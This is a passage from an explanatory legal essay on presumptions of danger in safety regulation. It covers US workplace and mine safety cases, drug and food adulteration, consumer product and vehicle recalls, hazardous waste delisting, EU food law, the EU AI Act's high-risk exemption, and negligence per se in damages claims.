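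An employer can contest a citation before a judge of the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC), which is independent of the Labor Department, and then in a federal appeals court. The department must prove four things, each on the balance of probabilities. In *Sanderson Farms, Incorporated v. OSHRC* (2016), the Fifth Circuit considered evidence about a saw.

| What the department must prove | Evidence on the chicken saw |
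|---|---|
| The standard applies | The arbor was part of a horizontal shaft less than seven feet from the floor |
| The employer did not comply | Nothing enclosed the arbor |
| Workers had access to the condition | Their hands came within six to eight inches of it |
| The employer knew of the condition, or could have known with reasonable diligence | Supervisors knew that the arbor had no guard |

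Danger is not one of the elements that must be proved. In one case, a manager testified that the company had not installed guards because it did not believe the arbor was hazardous. The testimony did not help the company, and the court cited it as evidence that the company knew the guards were missing.

Employers can still win on the four elements. At the plant's deboning station, the inspector had also cited a metal key that stuck out between a sixteenth and an eighth of an inch from the end of a slowly turning shaft. He relied on the rule that shaft ends must be smooth, but the court set this citation aside because another rule dealt specifically with projecting keys.

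The access requirement also partly takes the place of proof of danger. The owner of an unguarded press behind a locked door would probably escape a citation, because no worker could get near it. If the operator stands two metres away but someone could be expected to walk up to the jaws, the owner would probably be cited.

Sanderson Farms argued that an employer should be able to defeat the department's initial case by showing that there was no hazard, but the court disagreed. Because OSHA has to identify a hazard before it issues a standard, courts presume the hazard when the department enforces the standard, unless the standard itself requires proof. "Presume" is imprecise because danger is not an element of the violation, as with California's offence of driving above a blood alcohol limit. The employer therefore has nothing to rebut at this stage.

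### A disputed footnote

The company relied on a footnote in an earlier case, the Fifth Circuit's *Bunge Corporation v. Secretary of Labor* (1981). Bunge ran a grain elevator at Destrehan, Louisiana, that generated about 59 tons of grain dust a day. In 1978 an inspector found 42 accumulations of dust and grain, one of them 21 inches deep. Some of the grain had been there long enough to sprout. OSHA cited Bunge under a housekeeping rule that requires workplaces to be "clean and orderly", and an OSHRC judge imposed a $10,000 penalty.

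Bunge admitted that the dust was present but argued that the housekeeping rule was meant to prevent tripping and slipping, so the department could not apply it to explosions without proving an explosion hazard. The court held that the type of hazard did not matter in deciding whether Bunge had broken the rule. Because the rule prohibited a condition, the department had to prove only that the condition existed and that workers were exposed to it.

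The footnote added that, because courts presume the hazard, an employer could rebut the case "by showing no hazard arises from the particular condition". Sanderson Farms read this as a right to contest danger before the department had established a violation. The Labor Department read it as a summary of the *de minimis* defence, under which violations with "no direct or immediate relationship to safety or health" have no adverse consequences for the employer. In 2016 the Fifth Circuit adopted the department's reading, noting that no court or OSHRC judge had adopted the company's.

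The two readings lead to the same result if the arbor is plainly harmless, but they differ when there is little evidence. On the company's reading, the manager's testimony might have been enough to require the department to prove danger. Under the *de minimis* defence, the employer must prove that the violation has almost nothing to do with safety.

It is hard to prove that a safety violation is harmless, as the Sixth Circuit's *Mayflower Vehicle System, Inc. v. Chao* (2003) shows. Mayflower's power press started only when the operator pressed buttons with both hands, which kept the hands away from the jaws. The standard required the company to fix the button stand so that only a supervisor or safety engineer could move it, but any worker could unscrew the bolts. A judge at the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission (OSHRC) called the violation *de minimis*, partly because a worker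 might harmlessly move the stand farther from the press. OSHRC overruled the judge and imposed a $2,000 penalty, and the court agreed. A worker could also move the stand closer, and the inspector had found that an operator could then press one button with a knee and reach into the press with the free hand.

An employer that has a better method than the standard can ask OSHA for a permanent variance. The Congressional Research Service's *The OSH Act* (2015) explains that the employer must prove that its method protects workers as well as the standard would. A variance applies only after OSHA grants it, so it would not have helped Sanderson Farms with its existing citation.

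### When the department must prove a hazard

Some standards make danger part of the violation. One requires protective equipment where there is "an exposure to hazardous conditions", so the department must show that the conditions were hazardous to prove a breach. The test is whether a reasonably prudent employer would have recognised the hazard. Drafters can hardly avoid such wording when they cannot list every job that needs goggles or gloves, but it means that danger has to be argued in each case.

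The general duty clause of the Occupational Safety and Health Act works similarly. It requires employers to keep workplaces free of recognised hazards that are likely to cause death or serious physical harm, and it covers dangers for which OSHA has no standard. Bunge wanted the court to treat its dust as a general duty case, because the department would then have had to prove four further things:

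- a condition in the workplace was a hazard to employees
- the employer or its industry recognised the hazard
- the hazard was causing, or likely to cause, death or serious physical harm
- a feasible measure would have materially reduced it.

As with a specific standard, the department must also prove that the employer knew or could have known of the condition.

The clause requires less proof of probability than its wording suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service, OSHRC treats a condition as a hazard unless it could injure someone only in a "freakish or utterly implausible concurrence of circumstances". "Likely to cause" then refers to how severe the injury would be. In one case, health care workers had only a small chance of catching hepatitis B, and most people who catch it recover. OSHRC still found death or serious harm likely because a small share do not recover.

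The department can also lose because its proposed remedy is unworkable. OSHA proposed that Cargill, the grain company, extend metal casings through the roof of a building so that a dust explosion could vent outside. Cargill showed that this would mean piercing the beams that held up the roof, and OSHRC rejected the proposal. When a specific standard applies, whether the remedy is workable is mostly argued while OSHA is writing the rule.

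Complying with a specific standard can protect an employer from the general duty clause, but not if the employer knows that the standard does not adequately protect workers.

### Grading a violation as serious

Danger also matters when the department classifies a violation. A violation is "serious" if there is a "substantial probability that death or serious physical harm could result" and the employer knew or could have known of the violation. Courts apply the probability to the injury, not the accident, so the department must show that an accident was possible and that, if it happened, it would probably kill or badly injure someone.

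In *Bunge*, the Fifth Circuit found it sufficient that an explosion was possible and that a blast from any source could shake dust loose from the ledges and set off further explosions, even though the evidence did not show an immediate threat. In the Sanderson Farms case, the judge accepted that loose clothing could catch on a saw's arbor and pull a worker in, breaking a bone, and that the power switch was out of reach. The Fifth Circuit did not accept the company's argument that the saw was safe because it had never injured anyone, and upheld the judge's finding that the violation was serious but of low gravity.

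The department must also prove that a violation is a repeat before it can seek the higher penalty for repeat violations. OSHRC had held that if an employer broke the same general standard twice, the employer had to show that the two violations were different. In *Bunge*, the Fifth Circuit rejected this because the Administrative Procedure Act put the burden of proof on the department, which had to show that the conditions were similar. A 1973 citation for dust met that test, but a 1975 citation under the same rule involved a different condition, hoses and scrap left in walkways.

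### Mines: likely injuries and slow diseases

In mines, much more depends on how an inspector grades a violation. The Mine Act of 1977 requires inspectors from the Mine Safety and Health Administration (MSHA) to issue a citation whenever they find a violation. They also decide whether it is "significant and substantial", meaning it "could significantly and substantially contribute" to a safety or health hazard. This finding generally raises the fine. If the operator's failure to comply was also "unwarrantable", a further unwarrantable failure within 90 days obliges MSHA to order miners out of the affected area. A pattern of significant and substantial violations can lead to similar orders. MSHA found no such pattern at any of about 12,000 mines in the year to September 2026, the third year in a row without one, according to Plant Services' *U.S. Department of Labor finds no mining operations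 have significant reoccurring violations* (2026).

The Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission (FMSHRC), which hears operators' challenges, set out a test for this finding in *Mathies Coal Co.* (1984). MSHA had to prove four things, which it lists in *What is the meaning of "significant and substantial"?*:

1. the operator violated a mandatory standard
2. the violation contributed to a distinct safety hazard
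3. the hazard was reasonably likely to cause an injury
4. the injury was reasonably likely to be reasonably serious.

*Mathies* concerned a rail vehicle that carried miners and had a broken sander, the device that drops sand on the track to help the vehicle stop. FMSHRC looked at the wet track, the curves and the slopes, all of which an inspector could see, and decided that a derailment or collision could well follow and would seriously injure the people on board.

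Coal dust does not fit a test that requires MSHA to prove a particular violation was reasonably likely to cause disease. Dust causes black lung over many years, and a miner usually has no symptoms until the damage is severe. If a miner falls ill after 35 years of excessive dust in a mine that takes samples every two months, he has worked through 210 sampling periods. Probably none of them would have made him ill by itself, so MSHA would fail to meet the test for any of them.

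In *Consolidation Coal Company v. Federal Mine Safety and Health Review Commission* (D.C. Circuit, 1987), the company admitted a dust violation but denied that it was significant and substantial. In January 1982 it had sent MSHA five dust samples from a West Virginia mine, taken near the worker with the dustiest job. They measured 8.1, 6.3, 5.1, 0.7 and 0.4 milligrams per cubic metre, an average of 4.1 against a limit of 2.0. The administrative law judge found that this exposure would not cause disease or contribute significantly to it. He still ruled against the company, because each such exposure was "a drop in the bucket", and fined it $150.

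In 1986 FMSHRC upheld the result by creating a presumption that a violation is significant and substantial once MSHA proves that the average dust level was above the limit. The operator can rebut the presumption by showing that miners did not breathe the dust, for example because they wore protective equipment, but not by arguing that a single exposure is harmless. In a 1987 FMSHRC case, MSHA agreed to drop the significant and substantial finding because the miners had worn respirators. The operator can also defeat the citation by proving that the samples were faulty.

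The company objected that FMSHRC had used a presumption to avoid a finding that Congress required. The D.C. Circuit had struck down a labour board's presumption on that ground two years earlier, but that presumption concerned what a union knew, which depends on the facts of each case. Here, the only case-specific fact was the exposure. The rest was general medical evidence that would be the same at every hearing.

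The company also argued that a short exposure had no rational link to disease. Congress had set the limit using studies of long-term exposure, and a House report had found virtually no chance of black lung below about 2.2 milligrams, even after 35 years. The court replied that this argument would mean no dust violation could ever be significant and substantial, however severe or frequent. Congress had required operators to stay within the limit on every shift. One FMSHRC judge later noted the evidence about 2.2 milligrams but held that he still had to apply the presumption to anything above 2.0.

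Twelve years later the same court struck down the subsidence presumption in *Babbitt*, because the agency had not shown that mining was the likely cause of damage within the zone the presumption covered. The dust presumption might well fail that test too, if it meant that one violation would probably make someone ill. It is easier to defend as a rule for who bears the consequences when no one can trace a disease to a particular exposure. An error under the dust presumption also cost the operator less. Consolidation Coal's lawyer said that the fine would normally have been $20 without the finding. FMSHRC has kept the presumption narrow, and in a 1995 decision did not extend it to an operator's failure to reduce dust by the deadline in an earlier citation.

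Some safety rules, such as those on escape from a mine, matter only in an emergency. An operator could always argue that an emergency was unlikely, so judges assume that it has happened and ask what effect the violation would then have. The D.C. Circuit approved this approach in 2013.

### A looser test since 2025

FMSHRC had meanwhile made the test stricter for ordinary safety violations. By 2020, MSHA had to prove that the violation itself was reasonably likely to cause the hazard. In September 2025, FMSHRC abandoned the whole four-part test, including that requirement, in *Secretary of Labor v. Consol Pennsylvania Coal Co.*

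The case began with two citations at a Pennsylvania coal mine, with penalties of $383 and $355. One was for a pin missing from a longwall shield, a heavy steel roof support. Without that pin, a second pin that was designed to break under strain could send pieces flying up to eight feet. The company said miners stood eleven feet away, but one of its witnesses put the distance at seven to ten feet. The other citation was for cracked light covers on a coal-cutting machine, and the mine released more than ten million cubic feet of methane a day.

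Two of the three commissioners concluded that the test had departed from the statute. The relevant provision of the Mine Act refers to violations that "could" contribute to a hazard and does not mention injury. They also thought that the 2020 version was almost as hard to meet as the test for "imminent danger", which Congress had reserved for more urgent cases. MSHA now has to show that miners are exposed to a violation that could contribute significantly and substantially to a hazard. The majority cited the dust presumption because it also depends on exposure rather than the likelihood of injury. The third commissioner agreed with the result but did not join their analysis.

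In North American Mining's *This is reasonably likely to cause reasonably serious injury* (2026), a mining industry lawyer predicted that "pretty much everything" would now count as significant and substantial. That is probably an exaggeration, since the majority said that the missing pin would not have qualified if the judge had believed that miners stayed out of range. But an operator can no longer win by showing that an accident was unlikely, which was often its best argument. The lawyer had also heard anecdotally that MSHA inspectors had not yet changed how they wrote citations.

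The company appealed to the Third Circuit, and the lawyer expected the case to be ready for decision by early autumn 2026. In August, FMSHRC was still applying the new test. In *Secretary of Labor v. Prairie State Generating Company, LLC* (2026), it sent a case about a damaged 995-volt cable back to the judge, although he had already found the violation significant and substantial under the stricter test. Its chair, Marco Rajkovich, agreed to send the case back but wrote that he would not have adopted the new test.

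### Who takes the samples

A presumption also depends on how easily the authority can prove the breach. This is now in dispute for silica, a dust from crushed rock that is more toxic than coal dust. In 2024 MSHA limited silica to 50 micrograms per cubic metre of air. The National Mining Association's *MINE Update 2025 Issue 28* (2025) reports that the Eighth Circuit suspended the compliance dates in April 2025. MSHA delayed enforcement indefinitely a year later. KFF Health News' *Black Lung Disease Remains a Threat, but Federal Officials Delay Effort To Address It* (2026) describes a federal health agency's August 2026 report that almost one in three central Appalachian miners with at least 25 years underground had tested positive for black lung, the highest rate in nearly 50 years.

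In November 2026 MSHA proposed to keep the limit but enforce it differently. WKYU's *Federal mine regulators move to loosen a major black lung safety rule* (2026) reported that operators would decide how often to test, and that MSHA would fine them only when a sample from its own inspections was at least 21 percent over the limit. The margin allows for measurement error, but a mine could reach 60 micrograms without a fine. Under the 2024 rule, MSHA could also rely on operators' samples. All five samples that proved Consolidation Coal's violation in 1982 came from the company.

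## Deeming products and waste dangerous

A regulator usually cannot tell by looking at two million tablets or a drum of sludge whether anyone is at risk, whereas an inspector who finds an unguarded saw can see who works near it. By the time someone falls ill, the owner may have sold the remaining tablets or buried the sludge. Deeming provisions let the regulator seize, recall or ban an item by proving only a fact about how it was made, what it contains or what it lacks. Some statutes, but not all, give the owner a separate procedure for arguing that the item is harmless.

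### Drugs judged by the factory

American law treats a drug as "adulterated" on several grounds, some of which require much less proof about the drug than others. The U.S. Code's *Adulterated drugs and devices* (2010) first lists drugs that contain a filthy or decomposed substance, then drugs prepared or kept in insanitary conditions where they *may* have become contaminated. It also covers any drug, whatever its condition, whose manufacture did not conform to "current good manufacturing practice", the rules on equipment, raw materials, procedures and testing.

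The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) enforces these rules. FDA's *Facts About the Current Good Manufacturing Practice (CGMP)* explains that testing alone cannot ensure quality, because a manufacturer may test only 100 tablets from a batch of 2 million. If one tablet in 1,000 were bad, a random sample of 100 would miss all 2,000 bad tablets about 90 percent of the time. Inspecting the factory can reveal problems that such a sample would miss.

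FDA can therefore ask a court to seize the drugs, or to order the company to stop breaking the rules, without direct evidence that any tablet is defective. It can also bring criminal charges. The manufacturer cannot defend itself by showing that its tablets meet their specifications, but it can argue that it followed the rules. This is often debatable, because "current" practice changes, and equipment that was excellent 20 years ago may now be inadequate.

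Yet FDA usually advises patients to keep taking the drugs, because the risk from a manufacturing breach may be minimal, while stopping treatment could do serious harm. FDA treats "adulterated" as a legal label that gives it enforcement powers, not as a medical finding. A drafter who reused the label elsewhere, for instance to require pharmacists to tell patients to stop taking a drug, would wrongly treat the breach as proof that the drug is dangerous.

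### The blackcurrant capsules

Food law shows how a legislature can reverse the burden of proof, and how an agency can be tempted to stretch the reversal. Before 1958, FDA could keep an added substance out of food only by proving that it was poisonous. In *United States v. Ewig Bros. Co.*, the Seventh Circuit (1974), the federal appeals court in Chicago, quoted a Senate report's explanation that experiments on generations of mice could take two years or more, while an unscrupulous processor could go on selling the food to millions of people. FDA might not even have known that a new additive was in use, according to a history of the law published by the National Academies Press.

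The 1958 amendment deemed every food additive unsafe until FDA issued a regulation setting conditions for its safe use. The definition of a food additive excludes substances that qualified experts generally recognise as safe. Ordinary food is still presumed safe, so FDA can stop its sale as injurious only by proving, on the balance of probabilities, that it harms health.

*Ewig Bros.* concerned smoked chubs, a Great Lakes fish, that contained the pesticide DDT. In an opinion by Judge John Paul Stevens, who later wrote the main opinion in the benzene decision, the court held that DDT was an additive in the processed fish, even though nobody had added it during smoking. The government did not try to prove that any fish was unfit to eat. It wanted FDA to decide which amounts were acceptable, because judges deciding case by case might contradict one another. One company argued that 8 parts per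 million of DDT was no worse than FDA's guideline of 5. Stevens replied that the company should use this argument to ask FDA for a higher limit, not make it in court.

FDA went further with blackcurrant oil, a dietary supplement. In October 1988 it seized 200 bottles of capsules. It suspected that the oil was unhealthy but could not prove it. FDA conceded that the same oil, sold in a bottle and taken by the spoonful, was a food, so FDA would have to prove it harmful. But it argued that the capsules had three components, oil, gelatin and glycerin, and that any component of a food could be an additive, which would mean that the sellers had to prove the oil safe.

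Two appeals courts rejected this argument within weeks of each other. The Seventh Circuit's *U.S. v. Two Plastic Drums* (1993) concerned a supplier's drums of the oil. The statute defines an additive as a substance that may end up "becoming a component or otherwise affecting the characteristics of any food". FDA read this as two separate tests, so being a component was enough. The court read "otherwise" to mean "similarly", which limited additives to components that change a food. The gelatin and glycerin were only a container, so the court thought calling the oil a component would make it "a component of itself".

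In *United States v. 29 Cartons*, Selya (1993) adopted the same reasoning for the First Circuit. FDA had objected that the ingredients of a cake mix are additives even though no one adds them to an existing food. Judge Selya answered that a cake mix missing one ingredient is still a cake mix, whereas a capsule without the oil is empty.

The courts decided who had to do the research, not whether the oil was safe, and they would not let FDA shift that burden by calling a food an additive. The difference from *Ewig Bros.* is narrow, since the statute's definition of an additive is broad enough to cover a pesticide that nobody meant to put in a fish. But FDA's reading would have turned every ingredient of every food into a potential additive and left little of the presumption that food is safe. In 1994 Congress took dietary ingredients out of the definition. The Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act,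 in the text hosted by LSU, now requires the government to prove each element when it claims that a supplement is adulterated.

Agencies that lack evidence will be tempted to use the strongest presumption available. A drafter can reduce that temptation by defining the category with criteria that do not depend on how the agency describes the product.

### A hair dryer without the right plug

The Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) can order companies to repair, replace or refund a product that is a "substantial product hazard". Normally this means proving a defect that creates a substantial risk of injury, judged by matters such as the number of defective products and how severe the injuries could be. Since 2008, CPSC has also been able to settle the question in advance for a whole class of products, by listing a feature whose presence or absence is deemed to be such a hazard. It must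 first determine that:

- the feature is readily observable
- a voluntary industry standard covers it
- the standard has been effective in reducing injuries
- there is substantial compliance with the standard.

Hair dryers were the first entry on the CPSC's list of substantial product hazards. Many people use them near a sink or bath, and the heating element is a bare live wire. CPSC's *Substantial Product Hazard List* (2011) describes what happened as the industry standard required more protection against immersion, using a device that cuts the power within a fraction of a second.

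| Period | When the standard required the dryer to be protected | Reported electrocutions from contact with water | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980–1986 | Never | 110 | 15.7 |
| 1987–1990 | When switched off | 39 | 9.75 |
| 1991–1997 | Whether on or off | 12 | 1.71 |
| 1998–2007 | Whether on or off, with most older dryers out of use | 3 | 0.3 |

The deaths dropped at each step, and engineers know exactly how the device prevents them, though other changes, such as safer bathroom sockets, may have contributed to the fall. Almost everyone now complies in both cases, but this is better evidence than the truck violations offered because the records go back to a time when nobody complied.

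Americans were buying about 23 million hair dryers a year by 2011, so even in the worst years very few unprotected dryers killed anyone. An unprotected dryer would not count as dangerous if danger meant that it would probably hurt its owner. CPSC's definition of danger avoids this problem because it includes the severity of the injury and the number of products in use.

CPSC estimated that more than 95 percent of the dryers on sale already met the standard. One commenter wanted it to require 100 percent before finding substantial compliance, but then there would have been no non-compliant dryers for the rule to cover. The high figure makes a conclusive rule fairer, since the industry has already shown that it can comply and the burden falls on a few firms. The requirement that the feature be observable helps customs officers, who can recognise a protected dryer by its large block-shaped plug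 without testing it. Listed products "must be refused admission" to the country, according to CPSC's *Hand Supported Hair Dryers*.

The rule has no exception for a dryer that is safe in practice. CPSC staff had already rejected the argument that some dryers consumers could buy were only for professional hairdressers. An importer can dispute whether the plug meets the standard but not whether its absence is dangerous.

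Later entries in eCFR's *Products deemed to be substantial product hazards* cover drawstrings on children's coats, decorative lights, extension cords and window blinds. The entry for blinds covers both cords that could strangle a child and missing manufacturer's labels. A label helps CPSC trace the maker of a dangerous blind, but its absence does not itself create a strangulation risk. The deeming provision here enforces a paperwork duty by classifying its breach as a substantial hazard.

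### Vehicles: asking to skip the recall

A carmaker that finds its vehicles do not meet a federal safety standard must notify the owners and fix the vehicles free of charge. Nobody has to show that the fault is dangerous. The company can, however, petition the road safety agency NHTSA for an exemption on the ground that the non-compliance is "inconsequential to motor vehicle safety". It must file within 30 days of determining that the vehicles do not comply. NHTSA publishes the petition, takes public comments and publishes a reasoned decision.

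The burden of persuasion is on the company. NHTSA asks what would happen to someone in the kind of event the standard guards against, and whether that person would face a significantly greater risk than in a compliant vehicle. It gives little weight to how likely the event is, much as judges assume an emergency when they assess a mine's escape routes. In a 2016 decision against Aston Martin, the agency said that people rarely become trapped in cars, but that it matters to safety when they do. It has also rejected arguments that a fault is inconsequential because it affects only a few vehicles or because nobody has complained.

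A petition's chances depend heavily on the type of requirement. A petition over a misprinted label has a fair chance if the error would not mislead anyone about safe use. NHTSA describes the burden as harder to meet when a vehicle or part fails a performance requirement, and it has granted few of those petitions. One successful petition came from Osram Sylvania in 2013. NHTSA found that the company's non-compliant bulbs would not expose users to a significantly greater risk than similar compliant ones.

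The regulations set no deadline for a decision, and a hard case can take years. The same procedure covers safety defects, and in November 2016 General Motors petitioned under it to avoid replacing airbag inflators made by Takata, whose products had exploded and killed people in other cars. GM argued that its trucks were built differently and pointed to tens of thousands of airbag deployments without a rupture. NHTSA gave it extra time for tests, then denied the petition in November 2020, and GM had to recall about 5.9 million vehicles.

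A successful petition excuses only the recall. Dealers still may not sell non-compliant vehicles they have in stock, so the ban on sale remains a per se rule. This division is sensible because fixing an unsold car costs little, while recalling millions of cars for a harmless fault costs a great deal. Owners who receive too many trivial notices may also ignore an important one.

### Taking a waste off the list

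The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) lists certain wastes as hazardous, mostly by the industrial process that produces them. A listed waste is legally hazardous even if a particular factory's sludge contains very little of the substance that led EPA to list it. It generally remains so after being treated or mixed with harmless waste. The factory must follow costly rules on storage, transport and disposal unless EPA agrees to "delist" its waste.

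The petition covers one waste from one facility. The factory must show that its waste does not meet any of the criteria for which EPA listed it, using at least four samples that represent how the waste varies. Since 1984, Congress has also required EPA to consider other ingredients that could make the waste hazardous, so removing the chromium for which a waste was listed is not enough if the waste still contains lead. EPA then models what would leach out, and what people might drink or breathe, if the waste went to an ordinary landfill. The factory cannot rebut the presumption by promising to handle the waste carefully.

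If one load of waste in ten were too contaminated, four random samples would miss the problem about two times in three. EPA therefore usually makes an exclusion conditional on further testing and reopens it if the results change. Many states run their own hazardous waste programmes, and a federal exclusion may have no effect there until the state agrees.

Under the statute, EPA is to propose a decision within 12 months of receiving a complete application and make a final one within 24, "to the maximum extent practicable". Sampling and answering the agency's requests for more data take additional time, because the application must be complete before these periods start. Before 1984, EPA could temporarily exclude a waste and study it afterwards. Congress ended that practice, so delay now hurts the factory instead of helping it. Existing temporary exclusions lapsed if EPA had not made a final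 decision within two years.

In its review of the delisting programme's first 20 years, EPA counted 136 delisted waste streams at 115 facilities. That is few for a country with thousands of factories that produce listed waste, but the count doesn't show whether the rest of the waste was dangerous or delisting was too expensive to be worth pursuing.

Successful petitions can also show that the general rule is too broad. EPA had listed sludge from a process for coating aluminium as hazardous because the process used chromium and cyanide. When carmakers began putting aluminium parts in steel car bodies to save weight, their plants' sludge fell within the listing, even though their process used neither substance. After granting a series of petitions from car plants, EPA amended the listing in 2008 to exempt such sludge if it went to a suitable landfill. An agency that tracks who wins exemptions,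 and why, can correct a presumption without waiting for each factory to apply.

### European food: one bad item, a whole batch

Article 14 of Regulation 178/2002, the EU's general food law, bans the sale of unsafe food, meaning food that is injurious to health or unfit to eat. If one item is unsafe, the law presumes that its whole batch is unsafe, unless a detailed assessment finds "no evidence" that the rest is. An authority that finds glass in one jar can therefore remove thousands of others in the batch from sale without opening them.

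The exception requires no proof that the other jars are safe, so its strength depends on how detailed the assessment is. Opening ten more jars would probably reveal no evidence of glass, even if other jars contained some. A review of the production line might show that the glass came from a bottle that broke at a known time, which could clear the jars filled before then.

Under the same article, food that meets specific EU safety rules is deemed safe, but only for the aspects those rules cover. Authorities can still restrict or withdraw such food if they have reasons to suspect that it is unsafe. Damages law has its own presumptions, under which a breach can help an injured person prove that a product was defective.

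The EU's Court of Justice considered these provisions in *M.V.WOOL* (2022). The case concerned Listeria, a bacterium that can kill frail people and unborn children and multiplies even in a refrigerator. EU law set two limits for ready-to-eat food in which Listeria can grow. Food on sale could contain up to 100 colony-forming units per gram, roughly 100 live bacteria, if the manufacturer had satisfied the authority that the food would stay within that limit until the end of its shelf life. The limit for other manufacturers was no detectable Listeria in 25 grams, but the text applied this limit before the food left the manufacturer's control.

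Estonia's food agency found Listeria in M.V.WOOL fish products that were already in a shop, and applied the stricter limit because the company had not shown what the rules required. The court held that the stricter limit did not apply to food already on the market. The agency could still use its general power to act against food, even compliant food, that it had reasons to suspect was unsafe. It would then need evidence about the fish, because a positive test alone was no longer a breach.

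The Commission closed the gap in a 2024 regulation that took effect on 1 July 2026. Food in the shops is now also over the limit if any Listeria is found in 25 grams, unless the manufacturer has shown that the food will stay below 100 cfu/g, in which case that limit applies. The manufacturer has to produce this evidence before anyone finds a problem. The rule suits a hazard that grows over time, because a count taken on one day cannot show what the food will contain a week later.

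### AI systems on a list

The EU's AI Act uses a list for AI systems, as EPA does for waste, but lets the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name, take its product off the list. Annex III lists sensitive uses, including recruitment, credit scoring, and some policing and border control. Article 6 treats systems intended for those uses as high-risk. Providers may sell high-risk systems if they meet duties on matters such as risk management, data quality and human oversight.

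Article 6(3) makes an exception for a listed system that does not pose a significant risk of harm to health, safety or fundamental rights. Under the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), at least one of four conditions must also apply. The system must be intended to:

- perform a narrow procedural task
- improve the result of a human activity that is already complete
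- detect patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the earlier human assessment unless a person properly reviews it
- perform a preparatory task for an assessment.

Software that puts job applications into a standard format might qualify for the exception. A system that profiles people, for example by predicting from their personal data how reliable they will be at work, never can. The presumption is therefore conclusive for profiling and rebuttable for other listed uses.

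The provider must document its assessment and register the system before selling it or putting it into use, and must show the assessment to the authorities on request. Unlike a factory with a listed waste, it does not need anyone's agreement first. This avoids the delays of the vehicle and waste procedures, but the provider, which has the most to gain, decides whether the presumption applies. Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026) call the resulting danger "risk hacking" in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*. The Act defines risk as a combination of the probability and severity of harm, but neither it nor the Commission's guidelines gives a method for calculating it, so a provider can choose one that produces a low result.

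Registration is a modest safeguard because it shows the authorities which systems to check. In the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, the Commission proposed abolishing registration for systems that providers had exempted. Mondaq's *Council Of The EU Gives AI Omnibus Final Green Light* reports that the proposal failed, although the amended law requires less information. The Commission can also add conditions for the exception if reliable evidence shows that some listed systems are harmless. It must delete a condition if such evidence shows that deleting it is necessary to maintain the level of protection.

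Articles 79 to 83 set out what the national authorities can do if a provider wrongly exempts its system or a system raises other concerns.

| Article | Situation | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| 79 | The authority has sufficient reason to think that a system presents a risk | It checks whether the system complies with the Act and, if not, orders the operator to correct, withdraw or recall it, normally within 15 working days at most |
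| 80 | The authority has sufficient reason to think that a provider wrongly used the Article 6(3) exception | It evaluates the system and, if it is high-risk, orders the provider to meet the high-risk requirements |
| 81 | Another country or the Commission objects to a national measure | The Commission decides whether the measure was justified |
| 82 | A high-risk system complies with the Act but still presents a risk | The authority orders the operator to remove the risk |
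| 83 | The provider has broken a formal rule, for example by omitting the CE mark, the declaration of conformity or the registration | The authority orders the provider to put this right and, if it does not, restricts, bans or recalls the system |

The scheme largely separates breach from danger. Suppose a company sells a recruitment system without the CE mark, which is the maker's declaration that its product meets EU rules. The missing mark does not prove that the system discriminates. The authority can act under Article 83 without showing that the system has harmed any applicant, but the first step is an order to fix the paperwork. If the system carries the mark and has met every requirement but still rejects qualified applicants because of their ethnicity, the mark is no defence. Article 82 applies, and the authority has to establish that the system poses a risk.

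Under Article 80, an authority that doubts an exemption must evaluate the system. It would naturally start with the provider's documents, and may look further if they are thin. A provider that misclassified its system to avoid the rules faces a fine, but one that made an honest mistake can avoid a fine by correcting the mistake in time. A careless provider therefore risks little until an authority examines its case. For general-purpose models above the Act's compute threshold, Article 52 instead requires the provider to present its arguments to the Commission.

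Nobody yet knows how often providers will use the exception or how often authorities will overturn it. The high-risk rules do not apply until 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, such as machinery.

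## Inferring fault, defect and cause in damages claims

An authority that withdraws an unsafe product protects future users, but anyone the product has already hurt must sue for compensation. In an ordinary negligence claim, the claimant must prove fault, meaning that the defendant failed to take reasonable care, and must also prove that this fault caused an injury and what the injury cost. In a product liability claim, the claimant usually has to prove that the product was defective instead of proving fault.

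Proof that the defendant broke a safety rule may help prove fault or defect, cause, or both. Suppose the operator of an unguarded press crushes his hand. The missing guard may prove that the owner was careless. But if the operator crushed his hand under a steel sheet that he dropped on his way to the press, the missing guard did not cause the injury.

### A buggy without lights

One night in August 1915, a car hit a buggy on a bend near Tarrytown, New York, and killed its driver. His widow sued the motorist for straying over the centre of the road. The buggy had no lights, although state law required them. Under the law of the time, her claim would fail if her husband's carelessness had contributed to the accident. The trial judge let the jurors decide how much the missing lights mattered, and they found for the widow.

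In *Martin v. Herzog* (1920), New York's highest court held that the trial judge had given the jury too much freedom. Judge Benjamin Cardozo wrote that the unexcused lack of legally required lights was "negligence in itself". Under this doctrine, called negligence per se, the legislature has already decided what a careful driver does, so jurors may not accept less.

Cardozo treated cause separately from fault. A driver without lights is liable only if the missing lights helped cause the accident. When a car hits an unlit buggy after dark, a jury may infer that they did, unless the buggy's side produces contrary evidence, for instance that street lamps had made the buggy easy to see. The breach therefore established fault, but on cause it placed only a burden of production on the buggy's side.

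Most American states follow some version of this rule. California's Evidence Code makes it a rebuttable presumption of fault, which the violator can overcome by showing that he did what a careful person who wanted to obey the law would have done. Other states treat a breach only as evidence of negligence. Many courts do the same for breaches of OSHA standards, because Congress said that the workplace safety statute does not change employers' liability in damages.

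A violator can also offer an excuse. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (2010), an influential summary of the law, accepts several. A driver may not have known, or had reason to know, that a tail light had just failed. A violator may also have made a reasonable effort to comply, or complying may have been more dangerous than breaking the rule. In *Tedla v. Ellman* (1939), two people pushing junk in baby carriages walked along a highway with the traffic behind them, although the law required pedestrians to face it. Traffic on the other side was much heavier, and New York's highest court refused to treat them as negligent for choosing the safer side.

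These excuses concern how sensibly the violator behaved. The press owner's claim that his machine is harmless without a guard is not such an excuse, although he can still dispute that the missing guard caused the injury.

### The harm that the rule was meant to prevent

In the English case *Gorris v. Scott* (1874), a shipowner carried sheep without the small pens required by an order under an animal disease law, and the sea washed the sheep overboard. Their owner sued, claiming that pens would have saved them. The court dismissed the claim because the order was meant to stop sheep from infecting one another, not to protect them from drowning.

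American courts use the same limit for negligence per se. The rule must have been meant to protect people like the claimant from the kind of accident that happened. A shopkeeper who breaks a rule against selling fireworks to children is not automatically negligent if an adult customer trips over a box of them.

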